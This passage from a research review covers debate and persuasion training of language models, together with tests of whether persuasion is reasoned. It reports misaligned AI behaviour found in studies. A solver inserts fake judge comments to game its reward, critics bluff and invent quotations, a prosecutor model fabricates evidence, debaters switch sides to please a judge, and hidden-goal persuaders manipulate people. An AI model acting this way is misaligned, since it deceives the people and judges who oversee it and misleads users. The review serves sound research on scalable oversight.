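They also gave the judge speeches from two consultants, one arguing for each answer, who couldn't see each other's arguments. This removed most of the difference between debate and ordinary consultancy, so much of debate's benefit came from hearing a case for both answers and relatively little from the rebuttals. But accuracy with two consultants didn't improve as the consultants became more persuasive.

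Debates about stories the judge can't read may also make the method look more effective than it is. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of that advantage must therefore come from debaters finding evidence for the judge, which is useful but different from exposing a bad argument.

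Another approach from 2024, the prover-verifier games of Kirchner and colleagues, trains a strong model (the prover) to write solutions that a small model (the verifier) can check. The verifier learns to judge whether the solutions are correct. In some rounds the prover tries to get a wrong solution accepted, which teaches the verifier to resist deception. Elasky and colleagues note that these games aim to make the reasoning easy to follow, whereas debate aims to make the conclusion true. A persuader needs both, because listeners can hardly examine reasons they can't follow.

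### One model as solver and critic

The fullest test of debate training so far is the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues. When the solver had no opponent, its reward rose while its answers got worse. To turn this into a debate, the researchers had the same model also play a critic, which reads each solution and argues that it is wrong. The judge then reads the problem, the solution and the critique.

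The judge votes on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is still the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's is 1 − r. Both parts of the training adjust the same weights. In some runs the solver could also write a rebuttal, which earned the same reward as its solution.

The model was in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers left unchanged. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon rose above it.

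| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points that separate training with the judge alone from training with the answer key, or about 45%. The gain is modest, and only one run used the answer key. Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued with a critic, but fell without one. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer to use.

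The judge's reliability followed the same pattern, falling steadily without a critic and holding up for much longer with one. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge's verdicts always match the answer key and about 0 if they are no better than chance. The coefficient is more informative than accuracy here because, if three-quarters of the solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 75% accurate but has a coefficient of about 0.

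The solver that trained alone learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge checked less and less, and its written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver that trained against a critic didn't learn to fake comments, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

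Irving and colleagues worried that two models might both learn to be honest, lose the ability to catch lies, and then one of them might start lying again. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by playing earlier and later versions of the solver and critic against each other, and found no clear sign of them. Both players improved at first and then levelled off.

The rebuttal turn made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the researchers handicapped the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. This judge was least reliable with no critic, more reliable with one, and most reliable when the solver could answer the critic. With the rebuttal, the solver became nearly as accurate as in an ordinary debate before the normal judge. A judge that can't work out the answer has to rely more on the debaters, so it gains more from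 hearing both of them.

In another test, the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers. The solver obeyed at first, but training soon overrode the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. This is some evidence that truth has an advantage in mathematics, but it doesn't show that the critic caused the recovery, because the solver also recovered without one.

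### Why the critic kept winning

In the first experiments, the critic's replies grew much longer during training, and the critic won on almost every problem, including those the solver had got right. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They got their good results only by limiting the critic's replies to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing its reward when it exceeded the limit.

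The critic had several advantages. The judge tended to favour longer arguments. The critic also read the solution before writing, so it could attack whatever looked weakest, while the solver had to write something that would survive any attack. And with a reward of 1 − r, the critic gained from every rejected answer, including correct ones. If the critic wins almost every time, the solver gets almost no reward for either good or bad solutions, which probably explains why it stopped improving.

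A word limit makes it harder for the critic to overwhelm the judge, but it also leaves less room for honest criticism. Explaining why one step in a long proof is wrong may take more than 150 words, particularly when the judge is weaker than both debaters. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to find a less restrictive way to balance the game.

The limit didn't make the critic honest, either. The critic used bold type and capital letters, and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Against the handicapped judge, it often made up quotations from the solution. Under one version of its prompt, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and misleading the judge counted as a failure of its role. But by late in training it rarely confirmed anything, and behaved just as it did when prompted to attack.

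Kenton and colleagues tolerate this because they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as he can whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie if this makes the solver better. That seems reasonable for mathematics problems, but less so for a model that will later argue with people. The solver and critic share weights, so the developer would be deploying a model that had learned to bluff.

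An honest critic may also struggle to persuade the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train only the critic. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when they rewarded it for that, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So it could often tell whether a solution was right and still fail to convince the judge, which is a problem for the second and third premises of the argument for debate.

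In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge, but the results were less encouraging. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse.

Kenton and colleagues think the difficulty of the task explains much of the difference. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of the problems before training, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues see as a way to make the task hard enough again. In their own experiment, Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and adjusted all of the model's weights.

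These differences could explain why one solver had more to learn than the other. They explain the spurious objections less well, because the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also dominated the game until they limited its length. The fourth premise therefore looks the weakest. When it fails, the solver may still improve, as it did for Wells and colleagues, as long as the judge rejects correct answers a little less often than wrong ones. But the judge's verdicts are then weak evidence of whether a particular answer is right.

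### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested what makes a critic useful, without training any models. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem. A copy of it, acting as critic, argued for its own assessment of whether the solution was correct, and a weaker model judged. They compared this setup with consultancy by the proposer. Their score averages the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

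| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in judge's score with a critic (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, though a simpler prompt cut the first gain to 7.3 points. The changes for gpt-oss and for the smaller Qwen pair could easily be due to chance.

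Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions that it rejected hardly changed. Reducing wrong approvals is more valuable for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong answer teaches the solver to repeat the mistake.

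In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions, and the judge did less checking once there was a critic. It summarised the objection as if it were testimony instead of testing it. Since both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show whether meeting one would have been enough. Elasky and colleagues present the rule as a hypothesis, because five pairings are too few to establish it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal updated in June 2026, adds a mathematics test and gives a simpler condition, that the judge must be above a certain level of capability.

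Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, which fits what Kenton and colleagues found with their normal judge. Most of the benefit came from a single good objection. But these critics got no reward for winning and could agree with the proposer when it was right. Training a critic to win would encourage it to object every time, and a judge that didn't check the objections would then do worse than one with no critic.

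The same conditions probably matter for people. A second model that challenges the persuader will help a listener only if it provides information the listener lacks and the listener checks it. People in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could hardly tell when their partner was making things up, and they might be no better at spotting an invented objection.

### Arguing for what the model believes

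In the mathematics experiments, a false answer is one that does not match the answer key. Carro, Mester and colleagues point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) that lying also requires the speaker to believe the statement is false. They therefore used moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer to test whether models argue better for positions they hold.

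Carro and colleagues asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on 300 questions, five times each and then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each argued both sides of every question. All four won more often when defending the view they had given earlier, and the same was true when they argued without an opponent. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

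However, the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. When both debaters spoke at the same time, the judge picked the same side of a given question in 84.5% of trials on average, regardless of which models were arguing. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its decisions. If a judge trained on similar data holds similar moral views, a model that argues for its own beliefs is also arguing for the judge's. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would also have to measure the judge's views.

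Other findings count more directly against an advantage for sincerity. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments in which the same model argued for and against its own view, and was not told which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in every match-up but one, so speaking order affected the verdict regardless of what the debaters believed.

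The models also adapted to the judge. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described to a model a judge who would disagree with it, then let it choose a side. For example, a model that put duty before retribution was given a vengeful judge. The models often switched to the side the judge would like. Without a description, they rarely abandoned their own view. A model that chooses its position to suit the judge will win more debates, but its wins only confirm what the judge already thought.

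### Questions with no answer key

Most questions a persuader argues about mix facts with values, and debate should help more with the facts. An opponent can settle whether the last flood cost £6 million or £10 million by pointing to the council's accounts. The invented note in the bag theft persuaded the juror partly because there was no defence lawyer to say that it wasn't in the evidence. A critic with the same list of evidence could have pointed this out, but a critic can invent evidence too, so the judge also needs to see the list.

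Nobody can settle in the same way whether avoiding floods matters more than keeping the library open. An opponent can still make sure the judge hears about the library, which removes the worst omission. But once both debaters have the facts right, the debater whose argument better fits the judge's values wins. Further training then rewards the model for guessing those values, as the models in Carro and colleagues' experiment did when they changed sides.

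Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones when there is no objective truth to check against. A further result suggests that models could also have a stronger incentive to use tricks in such cases. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. For example, a trick that fools the judge about flood defences will probably also work in an argument about pensions, where facts about flood defences are little use. They plan to try debate on less clear-cut tasks next, possibly with a stronger model in place of an answer key.

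Persuaders also differ from debaters because they must argue an assigned position. Irving and colleagues say an advantage of their game is that nobody has to lie, because each debater chooses its answer and both may choose the same one. The solver in the mathematics experiment could likewise give any answer it expected to withstand scrutiny. A persuader that must argue for the flood barrier has no such choice, so if the evidence is against the barrier, it can only lose or mislead. Training against an opponent may then teach it to mislead more carefully. To get the benefit of debate, a trainer would have to let the persuader give up its position or retreat to a weaker one, and reward it when the weaker claim withstands rebuttal. For example, the persuader could argue that the barrier pays for itself only if a flood costs more than £2 million.

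Even without knowing the correct answer, a trainer can tell whether a debate is making progress. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the judge is still switching sides at the end, the verdict depends mainly on who spoke last.

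## Whether a simulated listener can stand in for a person

Most trainers use another language model as the judge or the listener, so the persuader learns whatever persuades that model. It learns to find evidence if the model responds to evidence, or to sound confident if the model accepts any confident claim.

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) measures a persuader by how often it gets a listener model to replace a fact with a falsehood. If this happens in a share P of cases, the listener's resistance is 1 − P. A listener that ignored every argument would have perfect resistance, but even a good argument could earn no reward from it.

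A simulated listener can therefore fail in two ways. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) calls a model gullible when it adopts a wrong answer under misleading persuasion, and stubborn when it rejects a valid correction. Suppose the listener thinks the last flood cost £10 million, but the council's accounts show £6 million. A stubborn listener keeps its figure after seeing the accounts, while a gullible one accepts £50 million because the persuader says so. Both failures spoil the reward used to train the persuader. A gullible listener rewards invented claims as much as evidence, and a stubborn one doesn't reward evidence at all, which gives the persuader a reason to try something else. Wei and colleagues used a stubborn juror that demanded overwhelming proof, and the prosecutor learned to fabricate evidence.

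### How easily models give way

Tan and colleagues measured both faults with 650 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional knowledge and 473 on safety, the latter with one safe option each. After its first answer, a model received three messages, which argued for a tempting wrong answer if it had been right and for the correct answer if it had been wrong. Every message began by claiming what the correct answer "actually" was, and most then gave a reason, an authority or an emotional appeal. The researchers repeated the question after each message.

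OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 56% of the knowledge questions correctly at first and 27% after three misleading messages, so it lost about half of its correct answers. The table shows how often four of the nine models changed their answers.

| Model | Knowledge: accepted a correction | Knowledge: gave up a right answer | Safety: accepted a correction | Safety: gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
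| GPT-4o | 85% | 51% | 26% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 71% | 64% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98% | 90% | 66% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 97% | 72% | 94% |

For a trainer, the gap between how often a model accepts corrections and how often it gives up right answers matters more than either rate alone, because it shows how much better a persuader does when it argues for the truth. For Llama on the knowledge questions, the gap is two points. On the safety questions, Llama and Qwen accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Even the positive gaps probably overstate how well the models tell right answers from wrong ones, because each model received corrections only on questions it had got wrong, where it was presumably less confident and more likely to accept any other answer.

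ToMAP used Qwen2.5 7B as its training listener, and Cheng and You used Llama 3.1 8B. Their training conversations were about debatable claims, on which Llama was hard to persuade, even for the trained persuaders. So a model that gives up almost any correct answer in a quiz can still hold on to an opinion in an argument. A trainer therefore has to measure how easily a model is persuaded in the kind of conversation used in training, rather than assume it is gullible or stubborn in general.

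The reasons in the messages made little difference to the weaker models, the seven open ones. They gave up 76% of their right answers when a message stated the wrong answer without a reason, 74% when it added supposed evidence, and about 66% when it added an emotional appeal. A persuader trained against such a listener would gain nothing by learning to argue, since asserting the conclusion works at least as well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did respond to content, giving up 32% of their right answers to bare assertion and 41% to evidence. But the evidence was for a wrong answer, so responding to it made them less accurate.

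All nine models date from 2023 and 2024. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), which tracks the turn at which a model starts to abandon a belief, also used models of about that age. Newer models may be harder to persuade. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that larger models and reasoning models are more resistant. However, Tan and colleagues found that the newer version of an open model was often easier to mislead on safety questions. Qwen2.5 gave up 75% of its right answers, compared with 44% for Qwen2. A model that is hard to persuade can also be a poor listener, because it may reject valid corrections. GPT-4o gave up the fewest right answers on safety but accepted only 26% of corrections, though that figure comes from the roughly 70 questions it had got wrong.

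### What moves models and what moves people

Han and colleagues defend ToMAP's use of a simulated listener by saying that models and people judge persuasion alike. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested this claim in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, using 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta for changing the poster's mind. Eight models then played the poster and decided whether each reply had changed "their" view.

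Chen and colleagues report the agreement between models and posters as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of verdicts agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, so a model guessing at random would agree with the posters half the time, however often it said yes. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.178, equivalent to agreeing on 58.9% of replies. The worst, GPT-4o mini, had a kappa of 0.079, equivalent to 54.0%.

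These figures slightly understate the models' accuracy. A poster may have skimmed a good reply, or changed his mind only later in the thread, and either case counts as a failure to persuade. Other people reading the same post would also often guess wrong, so a fair test would compare the models with them. Still, a trainer who uses GPT-5.5 in place of the poster would reward the wrong reply about four times in ten.

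The models made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of the replies that had not persuaded the poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of those that had. The instructions mattered as much as the model. When Chen and colleagues told Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it instead rejected three-quarters of the replies that had persuaded the poster. All eight models were harder to persuade when they predicted as observers.

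The next table shows which features were associated with success. An odds ratio above 1 means that replies with more of the feature succeeded more often.

| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Vocabulary different from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (just short of significant) | 1.05 |
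| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Han and colleagues are right about the strongest cues, since long replies with links did well with both people and models. The estimated effects of surface formatting are almost identical for people and models, although Chen and colleagues say that models favour it. The estimate for models is statistically significant partly because it pools eight models' verdicts on every reply.

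The clearest difference is that people were more often persuaded by replies that used words that weren't in the post, whereas models were more often persuaded by replies that stayed close to the post's wording. A persuader trained on a model would therefore learn to repeat the listener's words and leave out new points that might have persuaded a person. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of posters and 24% of the models playing them, but there were only about 60 such replies.

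Small differences like these matter more in training than in a survey. The persuader tries many approaches and keeps those that score well, so it will tend to find ones that work better on the simulated listener than on a person. Testing the persuader on other models only partly guards against this, because the eight models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters. When a persuader's gains carry over from one model to another, as they did for Cheng and You, the models may share a weakness.

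### The same debates before people and models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed the same debates to people and models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that most people know little about. In one pair, the United States in the 1970s either banned supersonic passenger flights or funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. A person who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will lean towards the second statement, which is false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words.

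The five experiments with people had 507 participants, but the main comparisons used far fewer. Among the 92 who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Another 80 people took part in the consultancy, where they questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements. Sixteen switched to the true statement and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

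The debate result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. The people who judged debates happened to start below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, which left them more room to improve. They finished with 53 right out of 92, which isn't clearly better than guessing. Their final accuracy was nine points higher than in the consultancy, but with groups this small, that difference could also be chance. The direction of the switches is better evidence because it compares each person's final answer with their first.

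Carro and colleagues tested models as judges in two ways. In one, the model gave its own answer before and after the debate. In the other, a prompt first assigned it a true or false belief about the technology, so that about half its initial answers were wrong, as people's were.

| Judge | Own belief: before and after debate | Assigned belief: before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | |
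| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Only three of the changes for models are statistically significant: those for GPT-5.2 when it judged from its own belief, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o when they judged from assigned ones. Three small open models became less accurate when they judged from their own beliefs, with Gemma 3 4B falling from 72% to 48%. The title's claim that weaker models don't correct their judgements is a little too strong, because some did, and several of the others already had most of the answers right.

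The results for assigned beliefs matter most for training persuaders, because ToMAP's listener and the stubborn juror also got their opposition from a prompt. People who began with a false belief about the technology went from 20% to 44% correct after the debate, although with 45 people this change isn't significant by itself. Claude Sonnet 4 with an assigned false belief fell from 13% to 8% correct, and GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. The debate seems to have given the models material for defending their role. Unlike the people, whose opinions were their own, the models were told both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues admit that the models may have found these instructions hard to reconcile.

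### Several judges at once

Using several judges might cancel out individual mistakes. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had seen the same debate and took the majority answer in each group. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when each vote was weighted by the person's confidence (p = 0.028 for both). The votes were answers people gave before discussing the debate with anyone. In one of the experiments that supplied these votes, people then discussed the debate in small groups, and their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

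Copies of one model gained little from voting. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.5% to 53.8%, which could be chance. When the copies had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. They tended to side with the majority whether or not it was right. In discussions that didn't require agreement, a judge who was alone in its answer abandoned it 26% of the time when it was right and 18% of the time when it was wrong.

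Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the judges also had different invented personalities, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. The practical lesson for trainers is to poll listeners separately and not to count copies of one model as independent opinions.

### Teaching a model when to yield

The obvious repair is to train the listener before training the persuader. Persuasion-balanced training, a method from 2024 that Tan and colleagues credit to Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, does this with conversations between two models that give different answers to a question with a known answer:

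1. At each turn, a program collects several possible replies, so the conversation branches into a tree.
2. It checks the answer at the end of every branch against the known one.
3. It scores each reply by how well the branches that follow from it turn out.
4. It pairs better and worse replies from the same point in the conversation and trains the model to prefer the better ones.

Suppose a model answers that the last flood cost £10 million, and its partner correctly says £6 million. Replies that accept the correction lead to more branches with the right answer, so training favours yielding. If the model is right and its partner is wrong, training favours holding firm. A model trained only on cases of the second kind would learn to reject every challenge to its answers.

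Tan and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, and it went badly. GPT-4o mini wrote an ideal reply to each persuasive message, refuting the message if it was misleading and accepting it if it was correct. The researchers then used DPO to make Llama prefer this reply to its own, and to prefer the right answer afterwards. "Resist" training used only the misleading messages, and "Holistic" training used both kinds.

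| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge: accepted a correction | Knowledge: gave up a right answer | Safety: accepted a correction | Safety: gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 99% | 97% | 72% | 94% |
| Prompt asking for caution | 99% | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Resist training | 14% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Holistic training | 89% | 74% | 70% | 14% |

Resist training made the model stubborn instead of gullible. Holistic training worked well on safety questions, where the percentage of corrections the model accepted minus the percentage of right answers it gave up rose from −23 points to +56. On knowledge questions, this difference rose only from 2 points to 16, and the model still gave up nearly three-quarters of its right answers.

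The difference probably arises because the model can often recognise the safe option from the options alone, without weighing the argument for it. On a question about law or chemistry that it barely knows, it would have to judge whether the reasoning is good, and the training doesn't seem to have taught it to do that. Both methods also need an answer key, so a trainer can use them to make a listener better on questions of fact. The trainer then has to hope that the improvement carries over to questions without an answer key, such as whether the town should build the barrier.

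### Fitting the listener to people

Another approach is to replace the language model with a cognitive model, a small set of equations for how people revise their beliefs, with numbers estimated from what people did. In a simple version, the listener updates by Bayes' rule but gives the evidence only part of its proper weight:

new odds = old odds × (strength of the evidence)^w

Suppose people start at even odds and hear evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. An ideal reasoner would move to odds of 4 to 1, or a belief of 0.8. If people on average move only to 2 to 1, or 0.67, then the weight w is 0.5, because 4^0.5 = 2. A fuller model could have separate weights for the length of a message or the number of claims in it. Fitting those weights requires measuring people's beliefs throughout a conversation, which the platform that Moore, Goodman and colleagues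 built can do.

A trainer can inspect these weights and choose which effects to reward. If people are swayed by sheer length, the equations can predict that effect and the reward can leave it out, which is much harder to do when the simulated listener is a language model. But something still has to read each argument and rate the strength of its evidence. If a language model does this, the persuader can learn to fool it, and the equations will then predict a large belief shift from an invented survey.

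Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues fitted a simulated listener more directly to data from people by training a reward model. The replies it selected were less accurate but persuaded people better, so data from people can make a simulated audience realistic enough to be useful.

### What a training audience would need

A simulated listener that faithfully copied real people would reward fabrication, because fabrication persuades real people. One that responded only to good reasons wouldn't, but it might reward arguments that real people find incomprehensible or irrelevant.

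A trainer could use one model, fitted to people, to estimate how far an argument would move a person, and a separate model, with access to the evidence, to check the argument's claims. The persuader would get no reward if any claim were unsupported. The invented confession in the earlier Old Bailey example, which earned more reward than honest evidence even after the penalty, would then earn none. The checker could still miss unsupported claims, so it would have to accept sound claims much more often than false ones on questions like those used in training.

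The simulated listener would also need beliefs of its own. A trainer could ask the listener model for its opinions beforehand and use only claims it already doubts, instead of prompting it to disagree. This would rule out many topics, because a model that agrees with most well-supported claims has few mistaken opinions for a truthful persuader to correct.

Finally, someone would have to keep comparing the simulated listener with people while the persuader trains, because a listener that predicts people's responses well at the start may stop doing so once the persuader has learned what works on it. This needn't cost much. At the £17 an hour that Carro and colleagues paid the people who judged debates alone, 300 conversations of 14 minutes would cost about £1,200 in participants' time. If the simulated listener's belief shift keeps growing after people's has levelled off, the persuader is learning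 what works on the listener but not on people, and training should stop.

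## Tests that would show persuasion to be reasoned

A listener's belief may shift by +20 because they worked through the costs of flooding and of the barrier, or because they read about an engineer's survey that doesn't exist. You can't tell which from the size of the shift, and adding participants wouldn't help.

Testers therefore have to do more than measure how far the listener's opinion shifts. They can read the conversation, vary what the persuader argues for, vary what the listener knows, or question the listener afterwards. Each of these tests detects only some kinds of unreasoned persuasion.

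### Auditing the techniques

A tester can read each conversation and mark the manipulative techniques in it. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind built this into nine experiments, published in March 2026, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and food supplements. About a third of the participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Another third talked with the same model, with a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information. The rest turned over cards that gave a one-sided case. Everyone rated their view before and after, then had the chance to act on it, for example by giving up part of a bonus to a campaign group. (The group was fictitious, as participants learned at the end.)

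A judge model searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, disparagement of other groups, and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the prompt asked for manipulation and 8.8% when it didn't. But on public policy, there was no detectable difference between the two versions in their effect on what people believed or did. Both outperformed the cards on three of the four measures, so the conversations did persuade people, but the extra manipulation added little or nothing.

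The results were less clear on the other topics, where the version told to manipulate strengthened more people's existing preferences about investments and reversed more people's preferences about supplements. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether more cues caused those differences. Results from India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so it is risky to test a persuader in one country and release it in another.

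Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in the listener's views, while disparaging other groups and sowing doubt about the listener's surroundings correlated with more. These correlations are exploratory, and the causation may be reversed, because a model may appeal to guilt when a listener is already resisting.

*The Hidden Puppet Master*, by Shen and colleagues, compares audit scores with belief shifts for each conversation. In their experiment, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Depending on the condition, the model had a harmful hidden incentive, a benign one, or none. For example, someone who asked whether mental health apps work might get advice from a model that was secretly promoting paid ones. The researchers then ran four published methods of detecting manipulation on the transcripts. Of the resulting scores, only a general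 rating of persuasiveness had a detectable correlation with how far people's beliefs moved, at 0.14.

Asking a model to predict the shift directly worked better, though not well. Four models read each conversation and the person's starting belief, and their predictions correlated with the real shifts at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding information about the person's background and personality hardly helped. GPT-4o had the smallest average error, about 14.3 points. But the average shift, ignoring direction, was nearly 16 points, so predicting "no change" every time would have done almost as well.

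Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, got a very different result from Shen and colleagues, using simulated users. They put 13 models through 1,000 scenarios of four turns each, and a judge model scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative strategies. Total manipulation correlated at −0.89 with the user's resistance. Part of the difference between the two studies is statistical, because each of the 65 data points in *CogManip* averages 200 conversations, which removes most of the variation between individuals. The same judge also seems to have scored resistance, so it may have rated users as less resistant because the transcript looked manipulative. The simulated user was GPT-4o playing a character with assigned weaknesses.

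*CogManip* gives a reason not to count all techniques equally. Flattering feedback was among the most common strategies, but the sharpest falls in resistance were associated with fabrication, false authority and a bait-and-switch tactic, which were all rare. None of DeepMind's eight cues covers invented statistics, so a persuader that avoided all eight could make up all its evidence and still pass an audit based on them.

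An audit of persuasion techniques finds attempts at manipulation but doesn't show whether they changed anyone's mind. To learn that, a tester has to vary the technique and compare the resulting shifts in opinion, as the DeepMind experiments did.

### Auditing the facts

Checking the persuader's claims can catch an invented statistic. Costello and colleagues had a model with web access rate the accuracy of the claims in their conspiracy conversations from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as false if it scored below 40. They ran the experiment with three versions of GPT-4o. In the table, "for" and "against" refer to the side the persuader took on the conspiracy theory.

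| Version of GPT-4o | False claims, for | False claims, against | Belief shift, for | Belief shift, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 11.8% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | 4.5% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | 4.0% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Adding a single sentence to the prompt removed most of the model's false claims and made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but hardly changed how well it argued against them. This is good evidence that much of its success in promoting the theories had depended on false claims.

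The bottom row also shows that, with few false claims left, the model still raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. It could do so by selecting true facts, since a fact check that scores claims one at a time won't detect what the model left out.

A high average accuracy can also hide an inaccurate claim that persuaded the listener. In the 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, a similar check rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but a listener might have changed his mind because of the other 19%. The auditor should ask the listener which claims persuaded him and check those first, although people can be wrong about what persuaded them.

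### Arguing for true and false claims

A model that persuades by giving good reasons should do better when it argues for the truth, because there are more good reasons available. A tester can have the same model argue for true claims with some listeners and false claims with others, then compare how much each group's beliefs shift.

The experiments in the table come close to this test. The fact-checker rated 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always on the true side. Participants started unsure, which left room to move in either direction. Without the instruction to be accurate, arguing the true side gave no detectable advantage on average. In the first experiment, the false side did 1.5 points better, with a 95% interval from 1.0 points worse to 4.0 points better.

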